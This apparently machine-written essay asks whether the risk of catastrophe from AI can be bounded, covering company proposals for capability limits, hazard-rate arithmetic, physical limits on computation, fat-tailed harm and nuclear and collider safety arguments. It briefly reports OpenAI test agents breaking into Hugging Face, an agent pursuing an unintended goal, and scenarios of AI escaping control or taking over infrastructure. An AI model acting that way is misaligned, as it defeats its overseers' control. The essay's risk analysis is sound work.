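# Setting a limit on AI risk: whether the danger can be bounded, and how much AI should be built

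## What a limit on AI risk could mean

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's two leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, in a post reprinted in full in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

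OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, competes with a handful of other companies to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The worry behind the call for a limit is catastrophe: mass death, the permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. AI does other kinds of harm too, and some, such as fraud, are already happening. A society can usually notice those harms and correct course, but it can't do that after extinction. Anyone who wants a limit on catastrophe therefore has to set it beforehand, on incomplete evidence.

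### Two questions in one word

Arguments about limits on AI often confuse two kinds of limit. One is like the load at which a bridge breaks, which exists whether or not anyone has worked it out. The other is like the ten-tonne limit for lorries on the bridge's sign, which people chose.

A limit on AI risk could mean a level or probability of harm that the danger from AI can't exceed. Whether such a ceiling exists, and whether anyone can know it in advance, are questions of fact. A ceiling exists in a trivial sense, because harm to the living stops at the death of all of them and a probability stops at 1. Someone setting a limit wants an upper bound well below those values and an argument that it holds. A limit could also mean a ceiling that people choose to impose, which raises the questions of whether they should impose one and, if so, on what and how high.

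Showing that the danger from AI can't be bounded wouldn't settle how much AI should be built. Engineers, for example, post weight limits on bridges without knowing the exact load that would break them. The opposite mistake, assuming that a limit on AI also limits the danger, is probably more tempting. A government caps something it can count, and the cap limits the danger only if the danger depends on what is counted.

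The questions are connected, though, because the size of the danger depends partly on what people do. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published an essay on the same day as Altman and Brockman. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he starts from the view that the risks of AI depend on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it, so they are not fixed probabilities. He accepts that nobody can bring the risk to exactly zero, but he thinks the right choices can make it very small.

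The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He thinks Amodei has to believe that good practice and moderate caution reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI while setting an example for its competitors. He agrees that careless builders can make things much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The main question, again one of fact, is how much risk would remain after the best choices that companies and governments would realistically make. An estimate like "the risk is 10 percent" is therefore incomplete until its author says which choices it assumes.

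### Severity, probability and time

The international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer this definition for frontier AI to that of the more general standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on objectives, including opportunities. The narrower definition keeps attention on people getting hurt, but it leaves out the benefits of AI that a limit would prevent, so those have to be considered in a separate step.

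It helps to keep the probability of harm and its severity separate for as long as possible. The certain loss of a thousand lives and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million both come to a thousand expected deaths, but they call for different precautions. A rule that caps expected deaths doesn't distinguish between them.

Both quantities are hard to determine for AI. In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can often specify and bound the ways a system fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is not true of frontier AI, which has general abilities and operates in open-ended surroundings.

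A probability of catastrophe also needs a time period. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through one month without a catastrophe is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886. The chance of a catastrophe within the year is therefore roughly 11 percent.

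The general formula treats time as continuous. Add up the hazard rate over the whole period to get the cumulative hazard H. The probability of at least one catastrophe in that period is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718... For a year at 1 percent a month, H is 0.12 and P is 11.3 percent. Over ten years at the same rate H is 1.2, and P is 70 percent, not 120.

If the hazard rate stays constant at any level above zero, H keeps growing and P approaches 1. H stays bounded only if the rate falls fast enough. If the hazard is 0.12 in the first year and halves each year, H never exceeds 0.24, and the probability of catastrophe over all future time stays below about 21 percent. People who hope that humanity can get through a dangerous period are hoping that the hazard will fall in this way.

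Hazards add up across companies as well as across months. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a worked example with illustrative numbers. It covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and assumes this period lasts 1.5 years at full speed. Full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and risk limits could reduce that to around 40 percent. With three frontier companies, the group says, 40 percent works out to roughly 1 percent a month per company.

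In the formula, a 40 percent probability means that e^(−H) is 0.6, so H is about 0.51. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and 0.51 divided by 54 is a little under 0.01. The 1 percent is therefore each company's monthly share, and a citizen living alongside all three would face a risk of nearly 3 percent a month.

The example also depends on the 18 months. If the limits slowed the companies down so that the same stretch took three years, and each company still ran a risk of 1 percent a month, H would be 1.08 and the probability about 66 percent, which is not far below the figure for full speed. A monthly cap bounds the total only when it comes with an end date or a falling rate. (AI Futures Project itself expects the risk to vary, with less of it early on, and would set the maximum for any single month above the average.)

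### How developers make a frontier model

Whether any of these numbers can be kept low depends on what the companies are building. A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The model's abilities come from training, which adjusts the weights, rather than from instructions written by engineers.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers gather and clean a huge collection of text, images and other data, and the network learns to predict it. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the next one more accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has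 learned a great deal about the world but isn't yet much use as an assistant.

Developers then train the model further on worked examples of the job they want done. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. People may judge which answers are better, or a program may check whether the solution to a maths or coding problem is correct. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification.

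A company then puts the model to use by wrapping it in software, perhaps with a chat window, filters against harmful requests and access to the web. A model given tools and a goal to pursue over many steps is called an agent. Some models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and extra computation at this point improves the answers. A company can also use a model for its own research before releasing it publicly, so some of the danger can arise before any customer has seen the product.

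A limit is hard to draft because new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and tests before release do not reliably show what a model will do outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that since January 2025 gains in ability have come increasingly from further training and from computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. A rule that covers only pretraining would therefore miss a growing share of these gains. Developers also can't recall a model's weights once they have published them for download.

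### Three routes to catastrophe

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Biological weapons are the usual worry. During 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining the materials, still hold novices back. The risk of cyberattacks is better documented. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in a set of real software.

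Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that for this to happen, a system must have the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people must have deployed the system where it has the opportunity. The tendency could come from a person's instructions, in which case the loss of control begins as misuse. Researchers worry more often about misalignment, where training leaves a system pursuing something its makers didn't intend. In one small experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

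Experts disagree about this route. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the behaviour in time. According to the same survey, systems at the end of 2025 could not bring about loss of control. That evidence is now a year old and dates from before agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman now argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, solving alignment would not remove the need for a limit.

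In an accident, an AI system makes a mistake where mistakes can kill, though nobody intended harm and the AI had no goal of its own. Today's models invent facts and write faulty code, and agents make this worse because they can act before a human can step in. A catastrophic accident would presumably require either a critical setting, such as a power grid, or the same flaw in many systems at once. Researchers have raised the possibility that interacting agents could fail together, but there is little evidence on this.

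### Four things a limit can apply to

A limit can apply to the worst harm a system is able to do. People can lower that limit by restricting what they connect the system to. An agent with access to cloud computing can cause harm in ways that a customer-service chatbot can't, even if both use the same model. Tight permissions make a failure less severe without changing the model. They work only as long as people maintain them and the system can't get round them, and commercial pressure encourages people to loosen them.

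A limit can apply to the probability of an existential catastrophe. AI Futures Project suggests a risk ceiling, a rule that each company must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month, with outside assessors judging compliance. The group regards this as the best kind of limit in principle, because it rewards a slowdown only when the slowdown makes people safer. It would also give companies a reason to choose a safer method even if that method were ten times less efficient. But the rule depends entirely on the assessors' judgment, and the existing outside assessment that the group cites contains no numerical estimate of risk.

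The third target is capability, which both November essays favour. OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold in a series. Amodei would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass a threshold unless safety has improved to match. Neither specifies the thresholds, which Amodei would leave to a qualified agency. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal also doesn't name a verifier or a penalty.

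Finally, a limit can apply to the amount or speed of building. The website Keep the Future Human argues for a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network, together with a rate limit. It says that controlling the abilities of unpredictable software all over the world looks close to impossible, while controlling computation is much easier. It concedes that some powerful and dangerous systems might still get through. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to such caps, but he does want to limit speed. Except for safety work, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.

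AI Futures Project calls capability, computation and pace imperfect proxies for risk. For example, two companies could train identical models with the same amount of computation, and one could keep its model in a sealed test environment while the other lets its model run a power grid. The two would look the same by capability or computation, but the second would clearly be more dangerous. However, an auditor can count chips, while nobody can directly measure the probability of extinction. A limit defined closer to the harm tracks the danger better but is harder to check. This trade-off seems unavoidable, and it is the main reason people who agree about the danger still disagree about what the limit should be.

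Whoever sets a limit must first find the worst harm, then bound its probability and decide how much risk is tolerable. Established standards fix the tolerable level before the analysis starts, as Ziosi and colleagues describe. Someone who sets it afterwards will be tempted to fit it to the estimate. The remaining steps are to weigh the benefits, choose a capability threshold and a measurement that can trigger it, set a pace, and write the rule into law.

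## Finding the worst harm an AI system could do

If no AI system could ever cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, nobody would need to bound the probability of those outcomes or write laws against them. So it makes sense to look for the worst case first. People have looked for an upper bound on that harm in the physics of computing, the limits of prediction and the slowness of the physical world.

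### Physical limits on computation

Computing uses energy, and physics sets a minimum for part of it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) must release heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Experimenters have since measured erasures that come close to it.

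Today's AI chips use far more energy per operation than Landauer's minimum for one bit. NVIDIA, the largest AI chipmaker, lists a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its current Rubin processors at 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second, in a format that stores each number in 4 bits. Dividing the power by the speed gives about 7 × 10^−14 joules per operation, roughly 25 million times the minimum. For the previous generation, Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA gives 1.5 × 10^16 operations a second at up to 1,400 watts, which is about 9 × 10^−14 joules per operation for the chip alone.

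Ordinary chips can't close most of that gap, because even a small multiplication involves far more than one bit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the standard chip technology. They started from Landauer's minimum and raised it by a factor of 10 to 100, so that each transistor would hold its state reliably. They counted at least 30 transistor switches for a 4-bit multiplication, then added the energy needed to charge the wires. Their central estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five. That is about 340 times Rubin's efficiency of 1.4 × 10^13. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. At that pace, chips would reach the ceiling in about 17 years.

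Total computation could keep growing after that, since companies can build more data centres. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, measures computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. It puts the physical limit at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, assuming computing uses 1 percent of the energy the Earth gives off. A much more pessimistic version, which assumes worse chips and no more energy than the world uses now, puts it at 8 × 10^34. The largest training run in the model's starting data took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so even the pessimistic limit allows more than a billion such runs every year. These limits apply to one kind of chip. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits and could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum.

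Shortages will probably hold companies back long before physics does. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points to power, cooling, networking and the time it takes to build data centres. In its model, a lack of hardware limits which abilities a company can deploy, but doesn't directly weaken the process by which AI improves AI. Better algorithms also reduce the computation a given ability requires. Such shortages delay a dangerous system but don't rule it out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the ultimate physical limits as too remote to meaningfully affect when very capable general AI arrives.

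It is much harder to say how intelligent a system running on all this hardware could be. The limit is probably above human level, but nobody knows how far above. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several points at which self-improving AI might stall. It could reach the limits of intelligence itself, but it could also stop well short of perfect reasoning, either at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks or earlier, because of some weakness in the AI that began the process. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a plateau near the human level unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems working together, because digital minds can take in information faster and move to better computers.

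### Limits on prediction

Some problems stay hard however much computing power anyone applies to them. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue this from chaos theory. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially:

error after time t = initial error × e^(λt)

where λ is the rate of growth. Better instruments reduce the initial error, but they buy surprisingly little time. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by ten days, and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by twenty. Weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. Nobody can reduce the initial error to zero either, because quantum mechanics forbids perfect measurement. For such systems there is a horizon beyond which no intelligence can forecast the details, though it may still be able to predict averages.

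Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain could matter for human safety. Single neurons can behave chaotically. If whole brains do too, in ways that affect what people do, even a superintelligence couldn't predict exactly how someone would respond to it, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. They say the questions about the whole brain are unsolved.

Readers of their essay objected that an agent often doesn't need to predict, because it can steer. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, so she keeps it in the parts of the table where she can still control it. One reader went further and argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer, since a tiny push in the right place has large effects later. Others answered that this works only with constant feedback, and that an opponent who reacts faster can cancel the pushes. Con artists already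 manipulate people well without any theory of the brain.

A simpler problem with applying the argument from chaos to the worst case is that destruction takes little foresight. Chaos limits fine control over the future, but a catastrophe doesn't require it. Someone who releases a contagious virus can't predict who will be ill in three months, and doesn't need to in order to cause great harm.

### Whether intelligence gives power

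The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that intelligence is only one ingredient of power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can keep control of the power even if the intelligence grows. They also expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology before it has large effects.

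Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, supports the argument with figures in an October 2026 Korea Times column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. The Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80 percent went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Mukunda thinks intelligence works best where feedback is quick and clear, as in coding and mathematics. A cancer treatment, by contrast, has to be tested on living bodies, which take years to respond. Research also gets harder as a field matures. The semiconductor industry needs over 18 times as many researchers to double the density of its chips as it did in the early 1970s.

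He also mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that makes the bottleneck precise. If a fraction p of a job can go s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose thinking takes 90 percent of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous. The project then goes ten times faster, and extra intelligence won't make it any faster until somebody speeds up the remaining 10 percent.

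Bottlenecks are a good reason not to expect miracles from AI next year, but they are a weaker argument about the worst case because they don't put a maximum on the harm. The Manhattan Project's plants were expensive and took years to build. That delayed the bomb but had no effect on how many people it could kill. Delay does protect people if they use the time to prepare, so bottlenecks may well reduce the probability of catastrophe.

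The bottlenecks also vary with the kind of attack. Biology would presumably slow the making of a new pathogen just as it slows curing cancer. Hacking wouldn't face that delay, because an attacker finds out within seconds whether an intrusion has worked, and by Mukunda's own test AI should be strongest there. An AI system might not need to build factories or armies if it could take over existing ones or persuade the people who control them to cooperate.

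A limit on AI's ability protects people only if it lies below the level needed for catastrophe, and that level is low. Governments with only human intelligence have built nuclear arsenals that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and an influenza virus with no intelligence killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. So even if AI can never be omniscient, it could still be catastrophic. One of Heninger and Johnson's readers imagined an AI equivalent to 10 trillion clever people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed. Such a system would still be unable to forecast the weather a year ahead, but it would be vastly more powerful than any government.

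Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* examines how much danger remains if the technological pessimists are right. The AI it imagines can't invent nanotechnology, can't improve itself much, and is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. Its advantages are fast reactions, an excellent memory and better strategic planning. The essay concludes that these advantages could plausibly let it do serious damage. This conclusion assumes that safety research has failed and that someone has given the AI the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable, so it is evidence of what could happen but provides little evidence of how likely it is. The essay also accepts a large part of the bottleneck argument. A data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and an AI in seventeenth-century London could do little more. A modern AI is dangerous partly because people have connected so much to the internet,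 and they could make that environment more resilient.

Nobody has found a ceiling on AI ability that is both well supported and low enough to help. Under the Asilomar principles, a list of guidelines for AI, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do when there is no consensus. Conn (2017) asked researchers about this principle in *How Smart Can AI Get?*. Roman Yampolskiy compared it to cryptography, where designers routinely plan for the worst case, and said that if the assumption proved wrong, "we will still be in great shape". But a society that prepares for a superintelligence that never comes may have given up a lot of useful technology. Dan Weld agreed with the principle but worried that it would distract people from nearer problems, such as lost jobs or terrorists using AI. Still, the principle seems right for the narrow task of finding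 the worst case. The downsides of caution should be considered in a later step, when someone weighs the benefits.

### Extinction and worse

The harm an AI system could do might have a limit even if there is no useful limit on its abilities. The death toll can't exceed the number of people alive, about 8 billion. Many philosophers think this count leaves out most of what extinction would destroy.

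Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors. He believed the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild a civilisation that might last for a very long time. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates how many future lives are at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there is room for 10^16 future lives, more than a million times the present population.

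One objection to counting future lives is that people who never exist don't lose anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create more happy people. On this view, extinction would be about as bad as 8 billion early deaths, perhaps somewhat worse because projects and traditions would also end. If future lives do count, and 10^16 of them are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 10 billion lives in expectation, more than everyone now alive. Some people conclude that preventing extinction should come before nearly everything else, while others conclude that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers is a bad way to make decisions.

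Some outcomes could be worse than extinction. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), worry about futures that contain suffering on a much larger scale than anything in history. A count of deaths would leave out both this suffering and a permanent loss of control in which everybody survives. The harm would still have a maximum in principle, because a finite amount of energy can support only so many minds, but that maximum would be far too high to help anyone set a limit.

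### Why a cap on deaths may not help

Suppose we put these worries aside and accept 8 billion deaths as the maximum. Knowing the cap still tells us very little about how much harm to expect, as a made-up example shows. Let every accident kill at least one person, and let the probability that it kills more than x people be

P(deaths > x) = x^(−a)

up to the cap, so that any accident that would have exceeded 8 billion deaths kills exactly 8 billion. This is a power law with exponent a. When a is 1, one accident in a thousand kills more than 1,000 people. When a is 0.5, one in a thousand kills more than a million. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, because the probability of a huge loss falls slowly as the loss grows.

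The average number of deaths is 1, the minimum per accident, plus the area under the curve x^(−a) from 1 to the cap M. It is 1 + ln M when a is 1 and 2√M − 1 when a is 0.5. Without a cap, the average would be infinite in both cases.

| | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median accident | 2 deaths | 4 deaths |
| Chance of more than 1 million deaths | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average, with a cap of 8 billion | about 24 deaths | about 179,000 deaths |
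| Share of the average from accidents above 1 million deaths | 42 percent | 99 percent |
| Average, with a cap of 10^16 | about 38 deaths | about 200 million deaths |

The typical accident is small in both columns, but the averages differ by a factor of about 7,500. With exponent 0.5, half of the average comes from a single outcome, the death of everyone, which has a probability of about 1 in 89,000. Raising the cap from today's population to Bostrom's 10^16 future lives multiplies the average by more than a thousand with exponent 0.5, but adds only about 14 deaths to it with exponent 1.

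Experience is a poor guide to which column we are in. Suppose regulators have a record of 100 accidents and the true exponent is 0.5. The true average is 179,000 deaths, but half of all such records would have an average below about 350, because the accidents that make up most of the true average are usually missing. The problem is worse for AI, because there is no record of catastrophes from which to estimate the exponent.

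### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman took this problem to its extreme in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), which presents a result known as the dismal theorem. He asked how much society should give up today to guarantee itself one extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future. An extra unit is worth more to someone who has little, so economists often make its value proportional to C^(−η), where C is the amount consumed and η measures aversion to risk.

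When η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much if a disaster cuts consumption to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it cuts consumption to a hundredth. If each further tenfold fall is only ten times less likely than the one before, each adds ten times as much to the expected value of the extra unit as the last one did, and the total is infinite. Taken literally, this result means that society should pay any price for the guarantee.

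Weitzman thought that tails this fat were hard to avoid. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, scientists have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. Once they allow for their uncertainty about the width, the resulting distribution has fat tails. He didn't believe the infinity was real, and he removed it by setting a lower limit on consumption, which he tied to the value society places on survival. But the answer then depended heavily on that value and grew without bound as the value rose.

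William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result depends on two strong assumptions, that the tail is fat enough and that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either assumption fails, the infinity disappears. He found the second particularly implausible because it would have society pay an unlimited amount to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), capped the value of an extra unit and showed that a thin-tailed distribution could then justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

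Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the theorem can't justify spending everything on one danger, because it would then justify spending everything on several dangers at once. Weitzman's point about sensitivity still holds, and the power-law example shows it without relying on infinities. When the tail is fat, the expected harm depends mostly on the cap and the exponent. With AI, people dispute the cap and have no data on the exponent. A limit based on a single estimate of expected deaths from AI would therefore depend mainly on assumptions about events nobody has observed.

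### Postponing failure

If the worst harm depends on how capable AI is when something goes wrong, the timing of a failure matters as well as its probability. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) build an argument on this in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. If she gets it, she will die from the fall instead of breaking a few bones. Safety measures for AI might likewise increase the harm if they only postpone the first failure until the technology is more powerful.

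The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. (They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make matters worse.

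An invented example shows how much delaying a failure could raise its death toll. If a failure today would kill 10,000 people and that number doubled with each year of delay, a failure in five years would kill 320,000. If safety work delayed the failure another five years, about 10 million people would die.

An optimist can deny that failure is certain, because a hazard rate that falls fast enough leaves a good chance that no catastrophe ever happens. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and doubt it can. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and each step closer to perfection is harder than the one before. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are reasons to expect failure, but they don't make it certain, so safety work could still reduce expected deaths. In the example,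 work that postpones failure by five years makes the toll 32 times higher. Expected deaths still fall if the work also cuts the chance of ever failing from 100 percent to below about 3 percent, which is a demanding but not absurd standard.

One could also deny that later failures are worse. People could limit the damage, for example by restricting what AI systems can reach, or powerful AI could help to build better defences. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same fallible people would have to run those defences, and that no defence can bring back the dead. The premise also faces a problem if there is a maximum possible harm. If the toll doubled every year, it would reach 8 billion in just under 20 years. After that, if extinction is the worst that can happen, postponing the failure does no additional harm and gives everybody more years of life. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote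 that their argument stops at the maximum if there is one, but add that AI may have no such limit, because it could enslave or torture people as well as kill them. So the philosophical dispute over whether anything is worse than extinction also affects whether safety work can backfire.

Some people accept that the first failure would be worse but care about the whole sequence of events. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. If we can save only the village, the first attack will kill more people, yet we should obviously save it. They present this as a challenge to the third premise, but it fits the second better, since it shows that a worse first disaster can go with a better outcome overall. They reply that the later attacks in the example are certain, while nobody can be certain of an AI catastrophe. A small early disaster might also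 prompt people to prevent a larger one, but that would be a terrible reason to leave out safeguards on purpose, because nobody can guarantee that the early disaster will stay small or that people will learn from it.

The third premise looks like the weakest to me​ as a general claim about safety.

The argument applies to chalk, which helps the climber go higher, but not to a rule that stops the climb. One reader on the forum LessWrong, who had skimmed the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, objected that it overlooks pausing or halting development, the main measure that many people worried about AI want. Cappelen and colleagues do, however, name bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument.

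A cap on capability keeps the worst harm an AI system could do from growing for as long as the cap holds. If a government lifts the cap before anyone has made more powerful systems safe, or a company finds a way around it, the worst possible harm starts growing again.

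## Bounding the probability of catastrophe by calculation, proof or testing

Someone who can't put a useful limit on the worst harm can still try to show that it is very unlikely. Physicists had to do this when people feared that an atomic bomb or a particle collider might destroy the world. Computer scientists have asked whether a mathematical proof could do the same for AI. Developers rely mostly on tests. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, though several of the methods would work for any definable harm.

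### Calculations from known physics

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the air. A hot enough explosion could make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion heated the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the case against this possibility in LA-602, a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

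LA-602 compared how fast burning nitrogen would heat the air with how fast the air would lose that heat as radiation. Even when nitrogen was assumed to be implausibly reactive, the calculated losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the closest point, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. The report still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. It calculated the ratio of losses to gains but did not estimate the probability of disaster.

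Particle colliders raised similar fears. They smash particles together at close to the speed of light, and critics worried that the collisions might produce a black hole or a clump of strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused the same kind of collision throughout the history of the universe, often at much higher energies, and that the Moon and stars have survived (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008, *Probing the Improbable*).

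Physicists had to revise this argument before they could use it to calculate a bound on the risk, because debris from a cosmic ray that hits the Moon flies off at great speed, whereas a collider can leave debris moving slowly enough to do damage. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, they considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Dangerous debris from those collisions would slow down, end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. From the number of exploding stars observed, the physicists put the chance of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation.

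Giddings and Mangano made a layered argument that the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would not produce dangerous black holes. Several physical theories imply that small black holes evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they also lost their charge, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will otherwise last, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe. The two physicists published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned one of less than 10^−40 in a talk.

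### Allowing for a flawed argument

A number like 10^−40 is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that a decision-maker needs the probability of disaster all things considered, including the possibility that the physicists made a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

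Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong we think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The chance that the argument is right and disaster happens anyway is just under one in a billion, while the chance that it is wrong and disaster happens is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the report's figure to 10^−40 would hardly change the total.

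The chance of error is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The RHIC calculation had around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk that the calculation gave.

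In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. They corrected for this and still found a risk below 10^−12 a year. An error at Los Alamos had worse consequences in 1954. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

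Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can be perfectly certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method, and conclude that even someone who is 90 percent sure the method is wrong should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

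The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, both are wrong only one time in a million, and the total in the example falls to about two in a billion. This is why the layered LHC review is stronger than the long chain of steps for RHIC.

### What AI lacks

The physicists could assess one process at a time using well-tested laws, and collisions like those in the colliders had already happened many times in nature. Nobody has an equation for calculating the probability of a takeover from a model's weights, and there is no record of superintelligences that turned out to be harmless. An AI system, or a person misusing it, might also look for a way around a safety measure, a problem the physicists did not have.

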